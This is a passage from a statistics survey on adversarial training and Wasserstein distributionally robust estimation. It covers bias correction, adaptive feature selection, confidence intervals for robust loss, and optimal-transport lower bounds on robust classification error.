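where $\hat\beta$ is the least-squares estimate. Multiplying by $\hat C^{-1}$ shows that the correction equals $\hat\beta-\hat\beta_\delta$. For example, take one feature with mean square 1, a least-squares coefficient of 1 with an RMSE of 1, and $\delta=0.1$. The robust estimate is 0.8995 with an RMSE of 1.005, and adding $0.1\times1.005$ returns 1.

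For other losses, the adjustment is approximately one Newton step from the robust estimate towards the unpenalized one. The adjusted and unpenalized estimates agree to first order, so the adjustment has no first-order advantage over fitting the model without an adversary.

Xie and Huo did not make this comparison in their simulations. They used two independent standard normal features, 500 to 2,000 samples and values of $\eta$ from 1.5 to 3, with five data sets for each sample size. The adjusted estimate always had a smaller mean squared error than the unadjusted one, in both linear and logistic regression. In the linear case, the unadjusted error should in theory be $1+\eta^2/2$ times as large, which is 2.1 times for $\eta=1.5$ and 5.5 times for $\eta=3$. The results confirm that the bias matters at these sample sizes, but least squares would also have avoided it.

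The adjusted estimate keeps a weaker form of the robustness guarantee. Suppose that, with high probability, the expected loss of $\hat\beta_\delta$ on new data is at most its robust loss plus a small remainder. If the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the coefficients, the same bound holds for $\hat\beta_{\text{adj}}$ with an extra term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The extra term is as large as the margin between the robust and the ordinary loss, whereas the original remainder can be of order $1/n$ up to logarithms. The condition on the loss excludes squared error on unbounded data and requires bounded inputs for the logistic loss.

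The argument uses only the distance between the two estimates, so it would also apply to the unpenalized estimate. The robust loss hardly changes because it is flat near its minimum. In the one-feature example with $\delta=0.07$, it is 1.145 at the true coefficient and 1.140 at the minimum.

### Weighting the attack by a first fit

The Euclidean adjustment selects no features. For selection, Xie and Huo modify adversarial training under the maximum norm and call the result adaptive adversarial training:

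1. Fit the model without an adversary, which gives $\hat\beta$.
2. Fit it again by adversarial training, allowing every disturbance with $|\hat\beta_j\Delta_{ij}|\le\delta$ for each feature $j$.

Feature $j$ can now move by up to $\delta/|\hat\beta_j|$. With $\hat\beta=(2,0.1)$ and $\delta=0.02$, the first feature can move by 0.01 and the second by 0.2. The dual norm changes accordingly, and the objective for linear regression is

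$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(|y_i-x_i^\top\beta|+\delta\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{|\beta_j|}{|\hat\beta_j|}\Big)^2.$$

In logistic regression, the same weighted sum appears inside the loss. To carry out the second step with an existing solver, one multiplies each feature by $\hat\beta_j$, runs ordinary adversarial training, and multiplies each resulting coefficient by $\hat\beta_j$.

In linear regression, the weights give $\delta$ the units of the output. If all outputs double, the residuals double but the ratios $|\beta_j|/|\hat\beta_j|$ stay the same, so $\delta$ must double too. Adaptive adversarial training therefore loses the pivotal property of the plain method, but it no longer depends on the units of the features. The weighted attack is also a poor model of a real attacker, because it allows the smallest changes to the features that most affect the prediction.

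For small radii, the penalty is approximately $\delta$ times the mean absolute slope of the loss times $\sum_j|\beta_j|/|\hat\beta_j|$. This is the penalty of the adaptive Lasso, which Hui Zou introduced in 2006, except that the mean slope depends on the fit. It acts very differently on relevant and irrelevant features. Let $\delta=\eta/n^\gamma$ and compare the pull of the penalty with the noise in the gradient, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$:

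- If $\beta_j^*\ne0$, the weight $1/|\hat\beta_j|$ settles at a constant, and the pull is of order $n^{-\gamma}$. For $\gamma>1/2$ it becomes negligible next to the noise.
- If $\beta_j^*=0$, then $\hat\beta_j$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, and the pull is of order $n^{1/2-\gamma}$. For $\gamma<1$ it overwhelms the noise and sets the coefficient to zero.

For $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, both conditions hold. Xie and Huo prove that the probability of selecting exactly the relevant features goes to 1 for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is also above 1/2, the estimates of the nonzero coefficients have the same limit distribution as if the relevant features were known in advance. With independent standard normal features, the total asymptotic variance falls from $\sigma^2d$ to $\sigma^2s$, where $s$ is the number of relevant features. At $\gamma=1/2$, the selection is still correct in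 the limit, but the estimate of each nonzero coefficient keeps a bias, which in this example is inversely proportional to the coefficient's size.

For independent features with variance 1, the second step has an approximate closed form. Let $\mu^2$ be $\delta$ times the mean absolute residual. The estimate is zero if $|\hat\beta_j|\le\mu$ and $\hat\beta_j-\mu^2/\hat\beta_j$ otherwise. With unit noise, $\eta=1$ and $\gamma=2/3$, this gives:

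| Samples | Threshold $\mu$, in standard errors | Irrelevant feature dropped | Shift of a coefficient of 1, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 95% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.9 | practically always | 0.08 |

When $\gamma>1/2$, a consistent first estimate can supply the weights only if the weights of irrelevant features shrink fast enough. Xie and Huo omit this condition when they remark that any consistent first estimate could be used. If the weights of irrelevant features shrink only like $n^{-a}$, the pull of their coefficients toward zero outweighs the noise only for $\gamma<1/2+a$. The unpenalized estimate has $a=1/2$, so the condition becomes $\gamma<1$.

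### Why plain adversarial training keeps irrelevant features

Plain adversarial training selects the right features only if it sets every irrelevant coefficient to zero. At $\gamma=1/2$, this requires a combination of normal variables for each irrelevant feature to stay within fixed bounds in the limit. A normal variable can exceed any finite bound, so Xie and Huo conclude that the selection fails with positive probability however large the sample is. For $\gamma>1/2$, the limit is a normal distribution, under which an exact zero has probability zero. Slower rates can give the right selection, but only with a large bias in the nonzero coefficients.

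In the earlier example with seven irrelevant features, the plain method dropped all seven about 2% of the time. Under the approximation used for the table, the adaptive method drops all seven 68% of the time with 100 samples and 99.98% of the time with 10,000.

### Simulations and real data

In the linear simulation, the output was $x_1+0.8x_2-0.4x_3$ plus noise, and the other seven of the ten features were irrelevant. The entries are Euclidean distances between the estimated and the true coefficients:

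| Method | $n=100$ | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, $\delta=n^{-1/3}$ | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.460 | 0.309 | 0.265 | 0.242 |
| Plain, $\delta=n^{-1/2}$ | 0.241 | 0.161 | 0.100 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Plain, $\delta=n^{-1}$ | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Adaptive, $\delta=n^{-2/3}$ | 0.161 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.025 |

The adaptive method beat plain training at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for every sample size. The third row is a harder test because the radius is so small that the fit is close to least squares. The adaptive method lost there at 100 and 200 samples and won from 400 on. One reason for the losses at small sample sizes is the size of the attack. At $n=100$ the radius is 0.046, so an attack on the three relevant features can shift a prediction by about 0.14, more than the stated noise standard deviation of 0.1.

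In large samples, knowing the relevant features should reduce the error of least squares to about 55% of its value without that knowledge. The ratio of the last two rows is 45% at 600 samples and 84% at 1,000. Such swings are expected because Xie and Huo generated a single data set and used its first $n$ samples for each column.

The logistic simulation had true coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1 and eight irrelevant features. With 1,000 samples, plain training with the largest radius had the lowest error, 0.122, compared with 0.181 for the adaptive method. With 10,000 samples, the adaptive error was 0.014, and the lowest error from plain training was 0.032. The adaptive error at 8,000 samples was only 0.003, partly by luck. The first-order formula predicts that the penalty shrinks the coefficient of 0.1 by about 0.05 at that sample size, so sampling error must have cancelled the shrinkage.

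On real data the gains are less clear. Xie and Huo predicted house values in California from eight features, using up to 1,500 training samples. With 100 samples, the adaptive method had a squared prediction error of 0.638 on test data, compared with 0.355 to 0.380 for the three plain versions. With 1,500 samples its error was slightly lower, at 0.321 against 0.323 for plain training with the smallest radius. The adaptive method may have done poorly with 100 samples because an unreliable first fit gave it unreliable weights.

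For pulsars, a type of star that astronomers identify from radio signals, the adaptive method had the lowest error at five of six sample sizes. But its error rose from 0.161 with 4,000 training samples to 0.285 with 15,000, which is hard to explain because more data should improve the method. The training set also could not have contained 15,000 samples, since 80% of the 17,898 candidates is 14,318.

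### Coefficients close to zero

The theorems about the adaptive method, like the limit distributions for plain adversarial training, treat every nonzero coefficient as large. This is misleading when a coefficient is only a few standard errors from zero. Leeb and Pötscher raised this objection to model selection in general, and Pötscher and Schneider (2008) analyzed the problem for the adaptive Lasso in *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* by letting the true coefficient shrink as the sample grows.

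They analyse linear regression with uncorrelated features, where the adaptive Lasso has the same threshold formula as above. Zou's conditions for correct selection without bias are $\sqrt n\,\mu\to\infty$ and $n^{1/4}\mu\to0$. Since $\mu$ is of order $n^{-\gamma/2}$ in adaptive adversarial training, these conditions hold exactly when $1/2<\gamma<1$. The objection therefore applies to Xie and Huo's recommended range, at least for independent features and small radii.

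To drop all irrelevant features in the limit, the threshold must grow without bound in standard errors, so it also removes some relevant features. If a true coefficient stays three standard errors from zero as the sample grows, an ordinary 5% test on the least-squares estimate detects it 85% of the time at every large sample size. With the table's settings, adaptive adversarial training sets this coefficient to zero 14% of the time at 100 samples, 87% at 10,000 and practically always at a million. At 10,000 samples, its mean squared error for the coefficient is more than eight times that of least squares.

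Pötscher and Schneider prove that the worst-case error over all true coefficients shrinks only at the rate $\mu$, which is slower than $1/\sqrt n$. Choosing $\gamma=1$ would restore the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but the model would then keep irrelevant features with positive probability.

Coefficients that survive the threshold can still be badly biased. At 10,000 samples, a true coefficient of 0.17 is 17 standard errors from zero, and the adaptive method almost always keeps it. But the penalty shrinks the estimate by about one standard error, so the usual 95% interval covers the true value only 83% of the time.

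Pötscher and Schneider consider it artificial to assume that every coefficient is either zero or much larger than this. They object that the assumption rules out coefficients that the data can easily distinguish from zero, and that the excluded range depends on the tuning parameter.

When the tuning makes selection consistent, any consistent estimate of the sampling distribution function, including one from the bootstrap or subsampling, is wrong by almost 1/2 for some true coefficients of order $1/\sqrt n$, with probability going to 1. Adaptive adversarial training is therefore a reasonable way to find features with large effects, but an estimated coefficient of zero is weak evidence that a feature has no effect. The adjusted estimate avoids this problem in linear regression, where it is least squares.

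### More features than samples

When $d$ exceeds $n$, neither procedure works as described. The matrix $\hat C$ has no inverse, and the first fit without an adversary has infinitely many solutions. For the Lasso, several groups of statisticians published a correction around 2014, known as the debiased Lasso:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{debiased}}=\hat\beta_{\text{Lasso}}+\frac1n\,M X^\top(y-X\hat\beta_{\text{Lasso}}),$$

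where $M$ is an approximate inverse of $\hat C$. If $\hat C$ is invertible and $M=\hat C^{-1}$, the result is least squares from any starting estimate, just as with the adjusted estimate. For a general $M$, the error is

$$\hat\beta_{\text{debiased}}-\beta^*=\frac1nMX^\top e+(I-M\hat C)(\hat\beta_{\text{Lasso}}-\beta^*),$$

where $e$ is the noise vector. The first term is approximately normal and gives the confidence intervals. The second is remaining bias. Each of its entries is at most the largest entry of $I-M\hat C$ times the sum of the absolute errors of the Lasso. Under the usual conditions these factors are of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ and $s\sqrt{\log d/n}$. Their product is negligible next to $1/\sqrt n$ if $s\log d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The debiased Lasso does not select features, since almost all its coefficients are nonzero.

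An adversarially trained estimate could replace the Lasso as the starting estimate in this decomposition if the sum of its absolute errors were similarly small. This is plausible under the maximum norm, because Xie and Huo's *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) shows that adversarial training is statistically optimal for high-dimensional linear regression. But Xie and Huo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how to reduce the bias of adversarial training in high dimensions, and they left open whether their adaptive method works there.

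The nearest existing method, from *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020), has a different target. It estimates the coefficients that perform best under a fixed Euclidean attack, assuming normally distributed inputs and measuring the attacked prediction against the noise-free output $x^\top\beta^*$. These coefficients are $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\beta^*$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\lambda$ depends on $\Sigma$, $\beta^*$ and the size of the attack. The method estimates $\beta^*$ and $\Sigma$ without any adversary, then inserts the estimates into this formula.

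When the outputs have no noise, $\lambda$ is zero for small attacks, so the best coefficients are the true ones, $\beta^*$. For independent features with variance 1, this holds for attacks of length up to 0.80. When the outputs are noisy, as in the earlier examples, even a small attack moves the best coefficients away from $\beta^*$.

The first stage can exploit sparsity even though the final coefficients are generally not sparse. Xing and colleagues use the Lasso for $\beta^*$ and a suitable estimate of $\Sigma$, and attain the best possible rate for sparse problems in which correlations between distant features fade. Additional inputs without outputs improve the estimate of $\Sigma$. In a simulation with 300 features, 200 samples and an attack of length 1, the risk was 1.14 with the Lasso in the first stage and 1.58 with least squares. The lowest possible risk was 0.78, and setting all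 coefficients to zero gave 1.89.

Xing and colleagues base their confidence intervals on a normal limit, which they derive for a fixed number of features with least squares in the first stage. In tests with two features and 1,000 samples, coverage was close to 95% except when attacks were so strong that the best coefficients were almost zero. With the Lasso in the first stage, they prove a rate but no limit distribution, so for $d>n$ their method gives estimates without confidence intervals.

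## Confidence statements about the robust loss

Confidence intervals for the coefficients do not show how much loss a fitted model would suffer under attack. The robust loss on the training data is a downward-biased estimate because the model was fitted to the same data. For a single fitted model, computing the robust loss on a separate sample avoids this bias. Bounding the error of every possible classifier, or giving a guarantee for a whole family of models at once, requires more theory.

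### Why the training value is too low

For fixed coefficients, the average adversarial loss over the training samples is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. Fitting selects the coefficients with the smallest average, which favours those whose average is low by chance. The minimum training loss is therefore, on average, at most the minimum population loss, while the fitted model's population loss is at least that minimum. Kuhn and colleagues note that different fields call this effect the optimizer's curse, optimization bias or overfitting.

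When the number of features is fixed, a second-order expansion gives the size of the gap between the fitted model's robust loss on the training data and its population robust loss. Let $A$ be the Hessian of the population robust loss at its minimizer and $B$ the covariance matrix of one sample's gradient there. With $n$ samples, the training loss is on average about $\operatorname{tr}(A^{-1}B)/(2n)$ below the smallest population loss, and the fitted model's population loss is about the same amount above it. In the one-feature example with $\delta=0.1$ and 400 samples, the gap is only 0.005, compared with a robust loss of 1.162.

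The trace grows with the number of features, and the gap can become very large. When $\delta$ is below the interpolation threshold, adversarial training fits the data perfectly, so its training value is $\delta^2\|\hat\beta\|_*^2$. With $\delta=0.01$ and a dual norm of 5, the training value is 0.0025, but if the noise has variance 1, the same model's robust loss on new data is at least 1.

### An interval from held-out data

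The remedy is to set aside $m$ samples and fit the model on the rest. Once the model is fixed, its adversarial losses on the held-out samples are independent draws from one distribution. If their mean is $\bar a$ and their standard deviation is $s$, an approximate 95% interval for the population adversarial loss is $\bar a\pm1.96\,s/\sqrt m$. This interval doesn't require the linear model to be correct or the coefficients to be chosen in any particular way.

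In the one-feature example, the fitted coefficient is 0.917 and there are 400 held-out samples. Each adversarial loss is $(|r_i|+0.0917)^2$. These losses have a mean of about 1.16 and a standard deviation of 1.53, so the interval is $1.16\pm0.15$. Most of that width comes from noise in the outputs, which is present even without an attack. Subtracting each sample's ordinary loss first gives a better measure of the harm done by the attack. The differences have a mean of 0.155 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so the interval narrows to $0.155\pm0.011$.

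For a linear classifier, the robust error is the share of samples with a margin of at most $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. If the classifier mislabels 120 of 1,000 held-out samples and the attack can push another 80 across the boundary, the confidence interval for the robust error is $20\%\pm2.5\%$.

At a finite order $p$ the samples share a transport budget, so the robust loss is no longer an average over samples. By duality, however, any fixed transport penalty $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the robust loss. One can choose $\lambda$ on the training data and then, for each held-out sample, maximize the loss minus the transport penalty over all possible moves of that sample. The average of these maxima plus $\lambda\delta^p$ estimates the upper bound, and standard methods give a confidence limit for that bound.

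These confidence statements require the exact inner maximum. For a neural network, a search can miss the worst disturbance. If it does, the lower end of the interval is still a valid lower confidence limit, but the upper end may be too low. The estimate also becomes optimistic again if someone compares twenty models on the same held-out sample and reports only the best.

### The smallest robust error any classifier can reach

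A robust error of 20% may mean that the classifier is poor, or that no classifier could do much better. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) distinguishes these cases by pairing samples from different classes. If two inputs are at most $2\delta$ apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint. The classifier must then give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

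Now pair as much probability from class A with probability from class B as possible, using only pairs at most $2\delta$ apart and never using more of a point's probability than it has. Every classifier errs on at least half of the paired probability. Some classifier attains this bound, by a duality theorem that for finite data reduces to a classical result on matchings. The smallest robust error is therefore

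$$\max_\pi\;\pi\big(\|x-x'\|\le2\delta\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a pairing that may leave some of each class unpaired. This is an optimal partial transport problem. Bhagoji and colleagues state it for two equally likely classes, and Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, likewise computes the best attack by matching.

In a one-dimensional example, class A has points at 0 and 1, with probability 0.3 each, and class B has points at 0.3 and 2, with probability 0.2 each.

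| $\delta$ | Pairs that can meet | Smallest robust error | A classifier that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0 | B from 0.15 to 0.6 and above 1.5, otherwise A |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0.3 | 20% | B above 1.5, otherwise A |
| 0.4 | 0 and 0.3, 1 and 0.3 | 20% | B above 1.5, otherwise A |
| 0.6 | 0 and 0.3, 1 and 0.3, 1 and 2 | 40% | always A |

At $\delta=0.4$ the attacker can confuse three of the four points, but the error stays at 20% because both A points can be confused only with the same B point. The classifier misclassifies the B point at 0.3 and gets everything else right. At $\delta=0.6$ it misclassifies all of class B, and a third of class A remains unpaired.

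Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the case of two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix and opposite means, where a linear classifier is optimal. If the covariance matrix is the identity, the means have length 2 and the attack is Euclidean, the smallest error is 2.3% without an attack, 6.7% at $\delta=0.5$ and 15.9% at $\delta=1$.

On image data, the gap between the error of robustly trained networks and the bound computed from samples widened as the attacks grew stronger, especially on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap may come from the bound rather than the networks. The smallest error on a sample is a minimum over classifiers, so on average it is at most the smallest population error, for the same reason that training loss tends to underestimate population loss.

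The optimism can be very large when any classifier is allowed. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a ten-dimensional unit cube and the label is A with probability 0.6 whatever the input. Every classifier then has an error of at least 40%, with or without an attack. In a sample of 442, however, the expected number of pairs from different classes within 0.1 of each other in the maximum norm is below 0.005, so the smallest error under attack on the sample at $\delta=0.05$ is almost certainly zero.

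### Limit theorems for the smallest error

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, derive normal limits for this quantity, but they have to soften the attack first because, with a hard cap on each move, the smallest error can jump when the data barely change. In their example, three equally likely classes each sit at a single point, and an attacker can just barely move all three to the same place, so the smallest error is 2/3. If one point starts even slightly farther away, the error drops to 1/3.

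Their adversary instead pays a price for each move, for example $(\text{distance}/\delta)^p$ per unit of probability with $p>1$. The general condition is a continuous, symmetric and strictly convex price that grows faster than distance, plus a technical condition on its shape. Meeting at the midpoint is again the cheapest choice, so for two classes the robust risk becomes

$$\max_\pi\int\Big(1-2\Big(\frac{\|x-x'\|}{2\delta}\Big)^p\Big)\,d\pi(x,x').$$

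As $p$ grows, the penalty approaches the hard limit. At $p=2$ and $\delta=0.4$ in the four-point example, the gain exceeds the penalty only for the pair 0 and 0.3, by 0.719 per unit. The risk is $0.2\times0.719=0.144$, compared with 0.2 for the hard limit.

The dual problem assigns each point $x$ of class $i$ a number $g_i(x)$ between 0 and 1. This number is the probability that the best classifier labels the point correctly after the attack, plus the adversary's penalty for moving the point. The risk is one minus the average of these numbers. In the example, $g$ is 0.281 for the B point at 0.3 and 1 for the other three.

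Let $\mathcal R_n$ be the risk computed from $n$ samples. If the population problem has a unique dual solution $g$, Kim and Kwon prove that

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\mathcal R_n-\mathbb E\,\mathcal R_n\big)\Rightarrow N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}[g_y(x)]\big).$$

The proof replaces one sample at a time and shows that the resulting change in $\mathcal R_n$ nearly equals the change in the average of $g$. In the example, $g_y(x)$ has a standard deviation of 0.29, so with 1,000 samples the usual 95% interval is $0.144\pm0.018$.

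This variance includes a covariance between the classes. Standard theory for transport between two samples assumes that the samples are independent. Here both classes come from one sample, so a surplus of A means a shortage of B, and each pair of classes $i\ne j$ has the covariance $-\mathbb E[g_i(x)1_{y=i}]\,\mathbb E[g_j(x)1_{y=j}]$. Omitting this covariance in the example would raise the standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.62.

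Uniqueness matters because different dual solutions can give different variances. If the A point at 0 in the example instead has probability 0.2, the same as the B point it meets, and the A point at 1 has 0.4, the loss of 0.719 can be assigned to either point or divided between them, and the variance depends on the division. None of these variances is right, because the sample risk is 0.719 times the smaller of two sample shares, and the smaller of two normal variables is not normal. With 1,000 samples, the expected sample risk is also about 0.006 below the population risk.

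For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove that the dual solution is unique if both classes have densities with connected supports and the best attack leaves some probability unpaired. Any two dual solutions have the same gradient, so on a connected support they can differ only by a constant. Both must equal 1 on the unpaired part, so the constant is zero. If the attack pairs everything, adding a constant to $g_A$ and subtracting it from $g_B$ leaves the risk unchanged but changes the variance, and the theorem does not apply. For three or more classes, they prove that the best attack is unique, but they still have to assume a unique dual solution for the limit theorem.

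The first theorem describes how $\mathcal R_n$ varies around its expected value. In the ten-dimensional example, that value is near zero while the smallest possible error is 40%, so a confidence interval around $\mathcal R_n$ would be narrow but far too low. The second theorem is centred on the population risk. It adds random noise with a fixed smooth density to the inputs, both in the sample and in the population, and proves a normal limit for the difference between the two smoothed risks. It requires that the tails of the input distribution are not too heavy and that the dual solution of the smoothed problem is unique. The limiting variance is the variance of $g$ after averaging over the noise.

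### From the limit theorem to a usable interval

Neither theorem includes an estimate of the variance. A natural candidate is the sample variance of the dual solution computed from the data. Kim and Kwon's stability result supports this choice, since the sample solutions converge to the population solution if the population solution is unique. However, they do not analyse such an estimate or test its coverage, and users have no way to check uniqueness.

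Smoothing adds its own bias, because the second theorem concerns the risk on noisy inputs. When moving a point is penalized by $(\text{distance}/\delta)^p$, the slope of $g$ is at most $p/\delta$, so smoothing changes the risk by at most $p/\delta$ times the average length of the noise. Keeping this bound to 0.1 at $p=2$ and $\delta=0.05$ requires an average length of at most 0.0025. In the ten-dimensional example, such weak noise leaves the samples of the two classes as far apart as before, so the smoothed sample risk is still close to zero. Stronger noise brings the classes together but makes the bias bound too large to be useful.

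The target is also a limit that applies to all classifiers, not the risk of a particular network. Kim and Kwon say that neural networks and losses other than the error count are open directions. They do bound how far the best classifier for the sample falls short of the best for the population, but for $d\ge3$ their bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. The class of all classifiers is too large for a faster general rate, so the bounds that shrink faster apply only to restricted classes of models.

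### Finite-sample bounds at a fixed radius

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound the error for a given family of models at every sample size. Let $V$ be the smallest population robust loss in the family and $\hat V$ the smallest one on the sample. If every loss lies between 0 and $M$, then for every $\varepsilon>0$

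$$P\big(V-\hat V\ge2D_n+\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/M^2},$$

and the same holds for $\hat V-V$. The term $D_n$ measures the size of the family by how many models it takes to approximate all the others, and for standard parametric families it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A second theorem covers the fitted model itself. Its population robust loss exceeds $V$ by $4D_n+\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(2M^2)}$, if the optimization is exact.

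The bounds do not depend on the radius, which suits an attack of fixed size. Birrell and Shen point out that an earlier bound for Wasserstein balls deteriorates as the radius shrinks, and that other bounds do not go to zero at a fixed radius. Their result covers ordinary adversarial training and softer versions in which a sample may leave its ball with a penalty. They also prove a version for classification in which the adversary reweights the samples after moving them.

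The constants are too large for a practical interval. Suppose a model has ten coefficients in a ball of radius 1, its loss lies between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by at most as much as the coefficients do. For adversarial training with 10,000 samples, two-sided 95% confidence requires $\varepsilon = 0.014$, which is also a valid margin for one fixed model on 10,000 held-out samples. But $2D_n$ is about 1.03, more than the largest possible loss. A million samples would reduce it to 0.10.

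The loss must also change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, and the same multiple must hold for the whole family. This rules out the error count, which jumps at the decision boundary. The upper limit $M$ rules out squared error and the logistic loss on unbounded data. If an adversary can move samples any distance subject to a penalty, the penalty must be bounded too, which in practice means bounded inputs. Networks with rectified linear units meet these conditions if their inputs, weights and losses are bounded.

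### Using the robust loss to bound the ordinary loss

If the radius only has to allow for sampling error, the robust training loss can serve as an upper bound on the ordinary loss on new data. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, showed that for general classes of models this works without an error term and without the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate of a ball that contains the population distribution. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, removed several restrictions, including differentiable losses and a squared Euclidean transport cost. They prove that, with high probability,

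$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_P[\ell]\quad\text{for all models in the family},$$

where $P$ is the population distribution, provided that $n$ is large enough and $\delta^p$ exceeds a constant divided by $\sqrt n$.

Le and Malick's radius, of order $1/\sqrt n$, bounds the transport cost. Expressed as a distance, the radius $\delta$ is of order $n^{-1/(2p)}$, which is $n^{-1/2}$ at order 1 and $n^{-1/4}$ at order 2. For losses with slope at most $s$, they show that the robust training loss exceeds the true loss by at most $s$ times a distance of order $n^{-1/(2p)}$, if $\delta$ is chosen at that rate and is not too large. The slower rate at order 2 loosens this bound and makes the radius a poor choice for estimating $\beta^*$.

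The proof works with the multiplier $\lambda$ in the duality formula. Le and Malick first show that, for small radii, the optimal $\lambda$ stays above some positive number for every model in the family. The sampling error in the dual objective divided by $\lambda$ then acts like a change in the radius, so a slightly larger radius compensates for it.

Their assumptions are compact data, continuous losses and a family of limited complexity, such as networks with bounded weights. Continuity allows hinge losses and rectified linear units but rules out the error count. The transport cost must be finite and continuous, which excludes adversarial training and the balls with fixed outputs that give the square-root Lasso. The radius must also be small enough that, for every model, the adversary cannot move all the data to where the loss is largest. The constants are again large. For linear regression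 with coefficients that may be zero, the constants guaranteed by the theorem require over two million samples if no move costs more than 1.

Rui Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* obtains a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ as a distance, up to logarithms, for Wasserstein order 2 as well as order 1. The true loss may still exceed the robust training loss by a remainder of order $1/n$, again up to logarithms. This radius suffices because the robust loss only has to cover the sampling error of each model's average loss, so the ball need not contain the population distribution. That error is proportional to how steeply the loss changes with the data, divided by $\sqrt n$, and the robust loss adds $\delta$ times a similar measure of steepness.

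For a single model, a confidence level of $1-e^{-t}$ requires a radius of $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$, where $\tau$ describes how concentrated the population is. For a whole family, $t$ increases by the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model in the family to within $1/n$. For standard normal data, $\tau=2$. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the radius is then 0.024 for one model and 0.143 for a family whose ten coefficients lie in a ball of diameter 1.

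At order 1, the losses must have bounded slopes and reach their steepest slope far from the data, as the hinge and logistic losses do. This rules out squared error on unbounded data. The population must also have tails about as light as a normal distribution's, which rules out double-exponential data. At order 2, the change in the loss's gradient between two points must be at most proportional to the distance between them, which rules out the hinge loss and networks with rectified linear units.

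The condition on the population is also stricter at order 2. It requires $W_2(Q,P)^2$ to be at most $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$, for every distribution $Q$. A population with two clusters separated by empty space violates it, because shifting a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability from one cluster to the other gives a squared distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ but a divergence proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.
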